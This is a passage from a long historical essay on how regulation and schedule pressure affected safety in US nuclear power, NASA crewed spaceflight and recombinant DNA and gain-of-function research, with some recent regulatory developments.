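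The Three Mile Island accident cast doubt on how much splitting up the AEC had achieved. The NRC had been independent for four years, but it had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and most of their assumptions. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, and nobody had passed the information on. President Carter's commission of inquiry found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" in key offices. The NRC put at least two resident inspectors at every plant, set up an office to study operating data and tightened operator training only after the accident. It also stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980.

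### The Soviet record

The Soviet Union ran its nuclear programme with the same haste and much less outside scrutiny. In September 1957 the cooling failed on a tank of liquid waste at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals. The waste dried out, heated up and exploded, spreading about 2 million curies of radioactivity over up to 20,000 square kilometres. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people away, some of them over a year later, and did not publicly admit the accident until 1989.

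On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl switched off safety systems for a test and lost control of a reactor that had no American-style containment building. Designers had known since 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power, but had not fixed the fault. About 30 people died within months, and UN agencies later estimated that radiation could eventually kill up to 4,000 of those most exposed.

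Chernobyl happened under a formally separate regulator, a nuclear safety committee that the Soviet government had created in 1983. The committee had little power to shut down a plant, and no free press, courts or parliament to support it. In the United States, much of the pressure on the AEC came from the press, the courts and Congress.

### Did separation make reactors safer?

Some evidence supports the argument that regulation mostly raised costs. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence, while the second, which got its permit in 1974, took 13. In the early 1980s, plant operators complained that constant new orders and paperwork distracted them from running their plants safely. A consultant's study for the utilities in 1994 found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and 41% of the plant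 employees it surveyed reported retribution from the NRC when they did not comply.

However, much of the slowdown came before the split, while the AEC was still doing both jobs. Longstreth and colleagues say the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 in 1970. Walker and Wellock give a smaller rise, from about a year in 1965 to over 18 months in 1970. A court ruling in 1971 then forced the AEC to carry out full environmental reviews, which added about two years to pending cases. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and borrowing became expensive. Utilities placed their last reactor orders in 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident.

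However, no American commercial reactor has melted its fuel since 1979. Plants also became more reliable, running just over 60% of the time in the 1980s and more than 90% by 2000. The NRC had become tougher, issuing eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. But utilities had their own reasons to improve, since an idle reactor earns nothing and the Three Mile Island accident had ruined an expensive plant. In 1997 government auditors faulted the NRC for tolerating declining performance at some plants, while its own inspector general criticised it for strictly enforcing rules that mattered little to safety.

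The most successful reform began in 1998, when Senator Pete Domenici warned the NRC's chair that he would cut the agency's budget by a third unless it based its oversight on risk. Two years later the NRC introduced a system that grades problems by their importance to safety. Both the industry and a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists liked it. A regulator can apparently cut pointless work without going back to promoting nuclear technology.

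These comparisons are inconclusive because we can't know how the 1980s would have gone with the AEC intact. Separation probably improved safety, mainly because the regulator no longer had a breeder programme to protect when it received bad news. The benefit was small until an accident forced the NRC to use its independence. Most of the added cost had other causes, including the way the NRC wrote and enforced its rules. A full account would also include the harm to health from building fewer nuclear plants and burning more coal.

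### Faster licensing since 2025

Congress began to shift the balance in 2024, when large majorities of both parties passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to revise its mission to avoid limiting nuclear energy unnecessarily. Trump went much further in *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order of 23 May 2025. He accused the NRC of trying to "insulate Americans from the most remote risks" without regard for the harm such caution does, and named AI among the industries that need the power. The order required the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.

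Trump's main evidence was that only two reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. That figure is a poor measure of the NRC's strictness because utilities ordered almost no new reactors for decades. The NRC also granted full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in the 1980s, most of which had received construction permits in the mid-1970s.

The order describes the NRC's mission as "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", which sounds a lot like the dual mandate. Unlike the AEC, the NRC still does not build or pay for reactors. The Department of Energy does fund reactor projects, and it now also authorises test reactors through its own pilot programme. Patteson (2026) reported in *Nuclear developers hit Trump’s July 4 deadline* that Trump ordered the department to have three running by 4 July 2026. Four reached criticality (a self-sustaining chain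 reaction) in time, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). The Department of Energy (2026) announced that the fourth did so at "zero power". Such a test reveals little about how a reactor would behave when hot or in an accident.

These tests can now help a company get a commercial licence. Trump had told the NRC not to revisit risks that the Energy Department or the military had already addressed, but the final rule is more cautious. Applicants may use the test data, but must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). A week later the NRC finalised new schedules for contested hearings, which often used to take years. It now aims to finish most of them in about a year,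 according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026).

The NRC also wants to drop the principle that operators must keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", even when doses are already below the legal limits. It would keep those limits and require stronger measures as doses approach them. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). Scientists disagree about whether very low doses do any harm. The change would affect small routine exposures and have little effect on the chance of a large accident.

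Some of the early results are good. The NRC finished its technical review of a new type of reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. Longstreth and colleagues welcome this but warn that agencies with deadlines and too few staff tend to resort to tricks, such as delaying the official start of a review, and the order calls for staff cuts outside reactor licensing. Trump has also fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, which makes it harder for the other commissioners to give unwelcome advice.

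Of the changes, the one to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards may matter most for rare, severe accidents. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that focuses the committee on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). There is a sensible case for this, since interviews with regulators and committee members suggested that the committee's reviews of familiar reactors were slow and rarely useful. Under the rule, the committee would still have reviewed Fermi 1. But its most important warning, about the China syndrome, concerned ordinary water-cooled reactors that had grown larger, and officials in a hurry could easily have called those routine.

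## How did schedule pressure affect safety in crewed spaceflight?

NASA tried probabilistic risk assessment about ten years before Rasmussen applied it to reactors, and dropped it because the results were so bad. It then lost three crews, 17 people in all, in 1967, 1986 and 2003. The death toll was far below the scale of a catastrophe, but investigators documented in unusual detail how a government programme with a deadline handled warnings.

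### The study NASA threw away

In the 1960s, planners tried to calculate the chance that a crew would reach the Moon and return safely. Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, reports two of their estimates in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. One team expected 30 astronauts to die before three came home safely, even if every system worked at least as well as anything built before. With three-person crews, that meant losing ten crews for each success, or about a 9% chance of success per mission. Another assessment put the chance below 5%.

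NASA's administrator feared that the risk estimates for Apollo "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work on them. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, later told Congress that the estimates were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*. The details are uncertain, and NASA's guide to risk assessment introduces the story with "Legend has it".

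The estimates were far too pessimistic about the spacecraft that flew. Six of seven attempted landings succeeded, and all seven crews came home. If each mission had only a 5% chance of landing, the odds of six successes in seven would have been about one in 10 million. But Harry Jones argues that fear of the odds made Apollo's engineers unusually careful. If so, the low estimates helped the missions succeed.

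NASA relied on engineering judgement and on failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers asked what would happen if each part failed, and put those whose failure could destroy the vehicle on a list of critical items. This method finds weak points without data on failure rates, which hardly existed for new machines, but it doesn't show which weak points matter most. As Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) point out, a critical part that almost never fails can be less dangerous than several unreliable parts that back each other up. For example, a valve that fails once in a million flights would rank above a pair of pumps that each fail once in 50, even though both pumps would fail on the same flight at least once in 2,500 flights.

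Dropping the risk calculations protected Apollo's public support and let engineers concentrate on fixing problems. It did harm later, when NASA designed the space shuttle without an overall estimate of risk. Apollo crews sat above the rocket and could escape if it failed, while shuttle crews sat beside the fuel tank and boosters, behind fragile heat protection, and had no escape system for most of the ascent. NASA did get some alarming figures in the 1980s and overrode them, so Harry Jones puts too much weight on one decision when he calls the end of risk analysis the fundamental cause of both shuttle accidents.

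### Apollo 1

On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch on the pad in Florida, sealed in a cabin full of pure oxygen, when a fire broke out. They died before anyone could reach them.

Fires in pure oxygen had already killed people elsewhere. Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme, recalled getting annoyed when the subject came up and insisting there was "no way there's going to be a fire" without a spark or a cigarette. *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) quotes Shea's remark and the astronaut Frank Borman, who admitted that nobody had seriously considered a fire.

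President Kennedy had promised a Moon landing by the end of the decade, and NASA planned to launch Grissom's crew in February. The spacecraft had arrived in Florida with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished. Shea or the launch managers could have postponed the rehearsal, but officials had not classed it as hazardous because the rocket held no fuel, so no rescue team was standing by. Haste explains the unfinished work better than the use of pure oxygen, which NASA had chosen years earlier because it made the spacecraft lighter and simpler, and had used without disaster on its previous crewed flights.

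NASA appointed its own board to review the Apollo 1 fire, led by the head of one of its research centres. The board never identified the ignition source for certain, but blamed vulnerable wiring, flammable materials and a hatch that took at least 90 seconds to open. Engineers removed much of the flammable material, added nitrogen to the cabin air used on the launch pad, and designed a hatch that opened in seconds. NASA also encouraged anyone on the programme to challenge a design.

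The Apollo schedule had room for the safety work from the start. NASA flew its next crew in October 1968, more than 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire, and still landed on the Moon five months before Kennedy's deadline.

### Challenger

The shuttle was harder to sell than Apollo. NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, at first promised 60 flights a year to show that the shuttle would be cheaper than ordinary rockets. By the end of 1985, NASA had never flown more than nine in a year. It planned 15 for 1986, including two planetary missions in May that would have to wait more than a year if they missed their launch dates. It had already postponed Challenger's January flight several times.

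Each of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters was a stack of steel segments with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. Hot gas damaged a seal as early as the second flight, in 1981. In 1982 NASA acknowledged that the backup ring might not hold if the first one failed, and put the joint in its most critical class. A few months later it signed a waiver to keep flying. The worst leak of gas past a seal came in January 1985, on the coldest launch up to then, with the joint at about 53°F (12°C).

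The forecast for 28 January 1986 was below freezing. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had less than an hour to assemble their data for a teleconference with NASA, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site.

1. The engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F. Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the boosters, backed them.
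2. NASA's managers objected that the evidence linking cold to leaks was inconclusive. One asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April.
3. Thiokol asked for a break. Away from the call, its senior vice president, Jerry Mason, told colleagues, "We have to make a management decision." Four managers then voted to launch, without the engineers.
4. Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching, and signed a statement to that effect.

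Thiokol could have stopped the Challenger launch by refusing to sign off on it, and NASA's booster managers could have accepted the company's first recommendation, which was not to launch. The senior officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument. Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe and could not.

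The engineers' charts concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which had happened in both warm and cold weather. Adding the available data on undamaged flights would have shown a much clearer pattern. Of the 23 earlier flights with recovered boosters, all four with joints below 65°F had heat damage or leaks, compared with three of the other 19. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250, though choosing the 65°F cutoff after seeing the data makes this evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. But no flight or full-scale test had covered temperatures near freezing, and Texas A&M University's *The Space Shuttle Challenger Disaster* (2017) lists too little cold-weather testing among the causes.

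A seal in a booster joint failed at launch, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard. President Reagan's inquiry, the Rogers Commission, blamed incomplete and misleading information, a conflict between engineering data and management judgement, and a management structure that let safety problems bypass key managers. NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months. It redesigned the joints, set up a safety office reporting to the administrator and brought back probabilistic risk assessment.

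### One in 100,000

NASA had been arguing about the boosters for years because of the risk from plutonium, not the risk to astronauts. The two planetary missions due in May would have carried plutonium, so analysts had to estimate how often a launch might scatter it.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of a booster failure |
| --- | --- |
| Contractor, from past launches | About 1 in 40 |
| US Air Force reviewers | About 1 in 100 |
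| Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel | 1 in 1,000 |
| NASA | 1 in 100,000 |

The NASA office that had commissioned the contractor's study replaced the study's figure with 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, based on "engineering judgment". The Air Force reviewers found no quantitative justification for this. The interagency panel, whose members came from NASA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon, based its estimate on analysts' records of 1,903 solid-rocket launches. The panel repeatedly raised the disagreement with NASA, and the two sides were apparently still arguing when Challenger flew. Silveira told Congress that 1 in 100,000 was a "design objective", meaning it was NASA's target for the booster.

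The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, found the same gap for the whole vehicle in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman concluded that management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy".

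By the time the shuttle program ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights was about 39% by the engineers' estimate and about one in 1.1 million by the managers' estimate.

Both groups seem to have been too optimistic about the early flights. According to press coverage quoted in Westgard QC's *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, NASA later estimated that the first nine flights each had a 1 in 9 chance of disaster, and that the next 16, ending with the Challenger disaster, each had a 1 in 10 chance. On those figures, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. Its managers took the 24 successes as proof that the design was safe, but the successes may have been luck.

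### Columbia

NASA's original design requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but insulating foam came off the fuel tank on more than 80% of the missions with usable pictures. In October 2002 a large piece struck a booster. Managers asked for a study and kept the shuttle flying. They were trying to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and NASA headquarters sent out a screensaver counting down to that date.

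Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, and 82 seconds later a piece of foam hit its left wing. Engineers asked three times for military pictures of the damage. Mission managers could have requested them, but they stopped the effort because they did not think foam could endanger the shuttle. NASA's computer model of debris damage was based on tests with pieces several hundred times smaller than this one. On 1 February hot gas entered through a hole in the front edge of the wing, and Columbia broke up over Texas, killing all seven astronauts.

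The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later judged that if NASA had learned of the hole in Columbia's wing early enough, it might have rescued the crew with another shuttle. A rescue would have been risky, but pictures of the wing could have revealed the damage in time to attempt one.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia to schedule pressure, years of tight budgets, the compromises made to get the shuttle programme approved, and "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices". It also found that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the 1986 Challenger accident. The Rogers Commission, which investigated Challenger, had called for independent safety oversight, but safety staff still relied on funding from the programmes they checked. The shuttle programme manager was responsible for cost and schedule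 as well as safety.

After Columbia, NASA inspected each shuttle in orbit, kept another ready for a rescue on most flights, and gave engineers outside the programme more authority over technical standards. The government also decided to retire the shuttle once the International Space Station was complete. Retirement took a dangerous design out of use but left the United States unable to launch its own crews for nine years.

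### Drift or gamble?

The Rogers Commission's account suggested that managers under pressure had knowingly taken a chance. The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find the same, but concluded that the cause was mistakes rather than misconduct. She called the process "normalisation of deviance", meaning that people come to accept repeated warning signs because nothing terrible has followed. The first damaged O-ring surprised engineers, but they studied it and found a reason to think the joint would hold, so the shuttle flew again. When it came back safely, they began to treat that amount of damage as normal, and slightly worse damage no longer seemed alarming.

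Much of the evidence fits Vaughan's account. NASA went through its usual reviews and signed formal waivers, so the decisions that looked like violations mostly followed the rules, though Harry Jones adds that the rules themselves may have been bad. Managers were confident enough to put a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, on Challenger. Even after the accident, NASA's chief engineer still put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, which makes little sense for someone who had knowingly accepted a risk of 1 in 100. A largely different set of managers made the same kind of mistake with foam 17 years later.

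Gradual drift explains the launch-eve teleconference less well. NASA had never launched in such cold, so nobody had grown used to it, and the engineers who knew the seals best had just advised against launching. The managers took a chance that night without knowing the odds. The booster estimates are also hard to explain by drift alone, since someone had to replace the contractor's figure with a more favorable one. Harry Jones quotes a retired NASA official as saying that some people at the agency began to "confuse desire with reality", which is somewhere between an honest mistake and a gamble.

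Vaughan's explanation, that NASA gradually came to accept anomalies as normal, seems right for the years before each accident. The decision to launch Challenger, made the night before, was closer to a gamble. Replacing reckless managers might prevent another gamble, but their replacements could also come to accept anomalies. To prevent that, NASA would need to ground a vehicle whenever it behaved unexpectedly, until someone explained why, and leave that decision to people with no schedule to meet.

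Harry Jones prefers a third explanation, that a vehicle with a built-in risk of about 1 in 100 per flight will eventually kill people however well its managers behave. That is probably true of the shuttle, which flew 135 times, but both accidents came from faults that NASA had seen many times.

### Who may launch plutonium?

The government has a more formal system for nuclear material in space. The 1963 memorandum on harmful experiments led to a 1977 directive that required the president's approval for nearly every launch of a nuclear power source. *White House Overhauls Launch Approval Process for Nuclear Spacecraft* (Ambrose, 2019) reported that by 2019 the safety reviews typically took four to seven years and cost at least $40 million each. An official complained that without guidance on acceptable risk, analysts kept analyzing until they ran out of time.

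Trump replaced the process in August 2019 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 20, the White House's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems*. It asks planners to keep the chance of a serious accident below three guideline levels, which depend on the largest radiation dose that any member of the public might receive:

- 1 in 100 for a dose between 0.025 and 5 rem. (Americans get about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.)
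- 1 in 10,000 for 5 to 25 rem.
- 1 in 100,000 for more than 25 rem.

The memorandum then sorts government launches into three tiers. A launch belongs in the highest tier for which it meets any of the conditions.

| Tier | Which launches | Who approves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Radioactive material up to 100,000 times a reference amount from international transport rules | Head of the agency sponsoring the mission |
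| II | More material than that; or at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a 5–25 rem dose; or a reactor using uranium enriched to less than 20% | Head of the agency, after review by an interagency safety board |
| III | At least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a dose above 25 rem; or a reactor using any other nuclear fuel | The president |

The president's science adviser can either approve Tier III missions outside defence and intelligence or pass the decision to the president. The transportation secretary licenses commercial launches in all three tiers.

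The triggers are stricter than the guidelines. A mission with a 1 in 200,000 chance of giving someone more than 25 rem is within the guideline, but it still goes to the White House. This is sensible, because a risk can be acceptable and still be too serious for an agency to accept alone.

However, the tier can depend on a probability that the sponsoring agency is responsible for calculating. Suppose one booster failure in 100 would expose someone to more than 25 rem. Using NASA's old estimate of the booster failure rate, the overall chance would be 1 in 10 million, and NASA's administrator could approve the launch. Using the interagency panel's estimate, it would be 1 in 100,000, and the decision would go to the White House. The safety board can point out gaps in the analysis, but it is not supposed to do its own, and it cannot stop a launch. The triggers also don't depend on how many people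 might be exposed, although the safety report must estimate that number.

NASA's next reactor should test the tier system. The agency plans to send the reactor to Mars in December 2028 on a spacecraft called SR-1 Freedom, using high-assay low-enriched uranium, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NASA and Radiant selected to receive HALEU* (2026). That fuel is enriched to below 20%, so the mission would fall into Tier II, or into Tier III if analysts found at least a one-in-a-million chance of a dose above 25 rem. In Tier II, the decision would belong to NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, who proposed the mission. In Tier III, it could belong to Kratsios, whose office launched an initiative to speed up space reactors in April 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Releases Space Nuclear Initiative*. Either official would be judging the safety of a technology he was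 promoting, as the AEC did with power plants.

### Artemis II

In 2022 NASA flew its new Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew, on a mission called Artemis I. The heat shield came back with charred material missing in more than 100 places. NASA had to decide whether to fly four astronauts on Artemis II with the same design.

NASA delayed the mission while engineers looked for the reason the heat shield had lost material. In December 2024 they announced that parts of the shield had not been porous enough, so gas had built up inside and cracked it. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reported that more porous areas of the same shield had not lost material in this way. The next capsule already had its shield attached, and replacing it would have meant a longer delay. NASA kept that shield and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere to limit the build-up of gas. It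 tested samples in furnaces, wind tunnels and laser laboratories, but did not fly another empty capsule before the crewed mission.

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher, publicly opposed the flight. Berger (2026) reports in *Is Orion’s heat shield really safe?* that Isaacman, who had just taken over NASA, spent half a day in January 2026 reviewing the findings with outside experts and expressed "full confidence" in the shield. But this review came about a year after NASA had settled on its plan, when the rocket was nearly ready.

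The Artemis II crew returned safely in April. Inspectors found nine places where the heat shield was missing char, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026). In October, NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed the shield performed as expected.

A safe return alone is weak evidence that the shield was safe, since even a shield with a 1 in 20 chance of failing would usually work. The fall from 103 to nine is better evidence because it tested the engineers' explanation, and the damage also matched their ground tests. NASA had set out to explain the first shield's damage before anyone flew, which it had not done with the O-rings or the foam. But an uncrewed flight could have provided the same evidence without risking four lives. Artemis II was the last mission for this version of the shield, according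 to *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire*, so later crews will depend on a changed design.

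## Have pauses and funding rules made biological research safer?

Biologists paused research in 1974 over recombinant DNA, made by joining genetic material from different organisms, and in 2012 over bird flu viruses they had altered. Both times, they stopped before anyone had seen the harm they feared. Governments also attached safety rules to research grants. These rules changed how laboratories work, but it is hard to show that they prevented a disaster. They also had no force in the Soviet Union, where tens of thousands of people secretly worked on biological weapons.

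### The pause of 1974

In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a class at Cold Spring Harbor in New York about her next experiment. She planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was alarmed that *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, might spread a cancer gene, and he urged Berg to stop the work. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the experiment (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

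In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy animal genes in bacteria. Many other laboratories could soon have done the same. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could discuss the risks:

- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not have in nature
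- joining genes from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria

The letter had no legal force, but Berg later said everyone had complied with the pause. Complying was easy because the pause covered experiments hardly anyone had started and was due to end within months.

### Two kinds of barrier

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They could not measure the hazard without doing some of the experiments that worried them. *Trust in Science*, a paper about a later debate on gene editing, quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who was there, describing "concentric circles of ignorance".

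The group decided to let most experiments resume under containment. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* reports that they agreed scientists should plan containment as part of each experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* explains that the first estimates would be intuitive and that scientists would revise them as they learned more. According to *Are null segregants new combinations of heritable material*, the biologist Sydney Brenner had already suggested graded risk categories to a British inquiry.

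The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most academic medical research in the United States, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary laboratory bench. At P2, staff kept the doors shut and limited who could enter. P3 laboratories had lower air pressure than the corridor, so that air flowed inwards. P4 laboratories had airlocks, showers and sealed cabinets, like those used for the deadliest viruses.

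Biological containment meant using bacteria that would die if they escaped. The lowest level, EK1, allowed K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades and did badly in the gut. EK2 required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required the same result in tests on animals or people. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, made the first EK2 strain by altering K-12 so that it needed a chemical missing from the gut to build its cell wall.

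| Source of random DNA fragments put into *E. coli* | Containment in 1976 |
| --- | --- |
| Bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Most mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Most primate tissue | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

Primate DNA got the strictest treatment because it was the most likely to carry viruses that could infect people.

The two barriers worked together. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so if a worker swallowed that much of an EK2 strain, about ten could survive with the foreign DNA. If good laboratory practice cut the chance of such an accident to one in 1,000 a year, an average of 0.01 bacteria a year would survive. NIH also banned six kinds of experiment outright, including cloning genes for potent toxins and deliberately releasing altered organisms.

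### Rules that came with the money

NIH made the guidelines a condition of its grants. Each university had to set up a biosafety committee to check experiments, and NIH could cut off money if researchers broke the rules.

Early enforcement was mild. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. They kept their funding. NIH was tougher on Martin Cline, a Los Angeles physician who gave altered bone marrow cells to two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's permission. He lost grant money and had to accept closer supervision.

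Private companies fell outside the guidelines because they did not take NIH grants. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, several of which would have covered industry, but none became law. Many scientists lobbied against them because they feared a rigid statute. NIH instead invited companies to register their work. But in 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the federal guidelines binding on everyone within its limits, after a panel of residents, most of them not scientists, had studied the question for months.

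The race to make human insulin showed how uneven the rules were. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard needed a P4 laboratory to work with the human gene, so in 1978 they flew to Porton Down, a former biological weapons site in England. There they found they had brought rat DNA by mistake. Scientists working with Genentech, a company Boyer had helped to found, built the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not cover, and won the race that summer.

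Stanford applied for a patent on the basic methods in November 1974, during the moratorium, and argued that a patent would help it control the technology for safety reasons. Yi finds little evidence that the patent made the technology safer, given the commercial race that followed.

### Why NIH relaxed the rules

NIH loosened its recombinant DNA guidelines in 1978 and again in 1980, when it allowed most work with E. coli K-12 under ordinary lab conditions. In 1982 it replaced the bans with case-by-case review.

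The US government relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA research for several scientific reasons. In June 1977 about 50 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and their chairman reported that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* used in the experiments, could not become an epidemic pathogen. That year biologists also found that animal genes contain long stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot cut out, so a bacterium that picked up such a gene was unlikely to make a working product.

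Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH ran the best direct test, which was close to the accident Pollack had feared. In a P4 laboratory, they put the genes of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli*. When they fed or injected mice with living bacteria that carried a single copy of the virus's genes, none of the mice became infected.

The historian Susan Wright has argued that the evidence was less complete than NIH made it seem. The specialists at Falmouth mostly asked whether an altered bacterium could cause an epidemic, and said less about whether it could harm the person handling it. Commercial pressure was also growing, and American scientists complained that colleagues in Europe had easier rules. But relaxing the guidelines amounted to a much larger test than any NIH had planned. Laboratories have since done enormous numbers of these experiments with little containment,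 and nobody has traced an outbreak to them.

### Was the question too narrow?

The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Some historians and sociologists have criticised the participants as technocrats who excluded people the technology might affect. One scientist who attended later complained that the meeting did "little or nothing about the broader issues" of big business in biology. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy, who had questioned scientists about the moratorium, objected that they had made public policy in private.

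Berg defended the narrow agenda. The meeting lasted less than four days, and participants struggled to agree even about laboratory hazards. A debate on ethics and war would probably have ended without any rules. Defenders of self-regulation can also point out that biologists raised the alarm themselves, when few outsiders understood their work, and that guidelines were much easier to relax than a law would have been once the evidence improved.

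The biologists at Asilomar wanted to continue their own experiments, so they had the same conflict of interest as the physicists who reviewed particle colliders. Even so, they chose stricter rules than the hazard turned out to require, perhaps because journalists in the room would report their decisions. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it as an overreaction. The conference's omission of commercial work did more lasting damage to the rules, because they had the least force there. The conference also left out biological weapons, but a 1972 treaty had banned them, and in 1975 it was reasonable to hope that governments were complying.

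### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme anyway. The treaty bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

President Nixon had ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. Soviet leaders expanded theirs, partly because the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded them that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. In the early 1970s they created Biopreparat, which claimed to make drugs and vaccines for civilians. Historians estimate that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak in the 1980s. Although Soviet biologists had attended Asilomar, the programme's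 scientists worked on plague and anthrax bacteria that would resist antibiotics, one of the experiments that Berg's letter had asked everyone to put off.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth but could not visit, and some respected American scientists found the official story plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Yeltsin admitted the military's role in the Sverdlovsk outbreak in 1992. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped the victims' locations and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

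Restraint without inspection failed because it let the Soviet Union cheat for two decades and gave the United States no way to prove its own compliance. Some Soviet officials assumed that the American programme had also continued in secret, and used that assumption to justify their own.

Inspection would have helped, though probably less than it does with nuclear weapons. A tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a laboratory can destroy its samples in an afternoon. When British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research, but their hosts denied working on weapons.

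Nixon's decision to end the American biological weapons programme was still defensible. His advisers thought that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, so the country gave up little that it needed, and a larger programme would have caused accidents of its own. A country that thought it was giving up a decisive advantage would have needed much better proof that its rival had stopped too.

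### Flu that spread through the air

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam made three mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret ten times, until it could travel between cages. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin put an altered H5N1 gene into the flu virus that had caused the 2009 pandemic.

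Gain-of-function research consists of experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. Most are harmless, and the dispute is about those that make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly.

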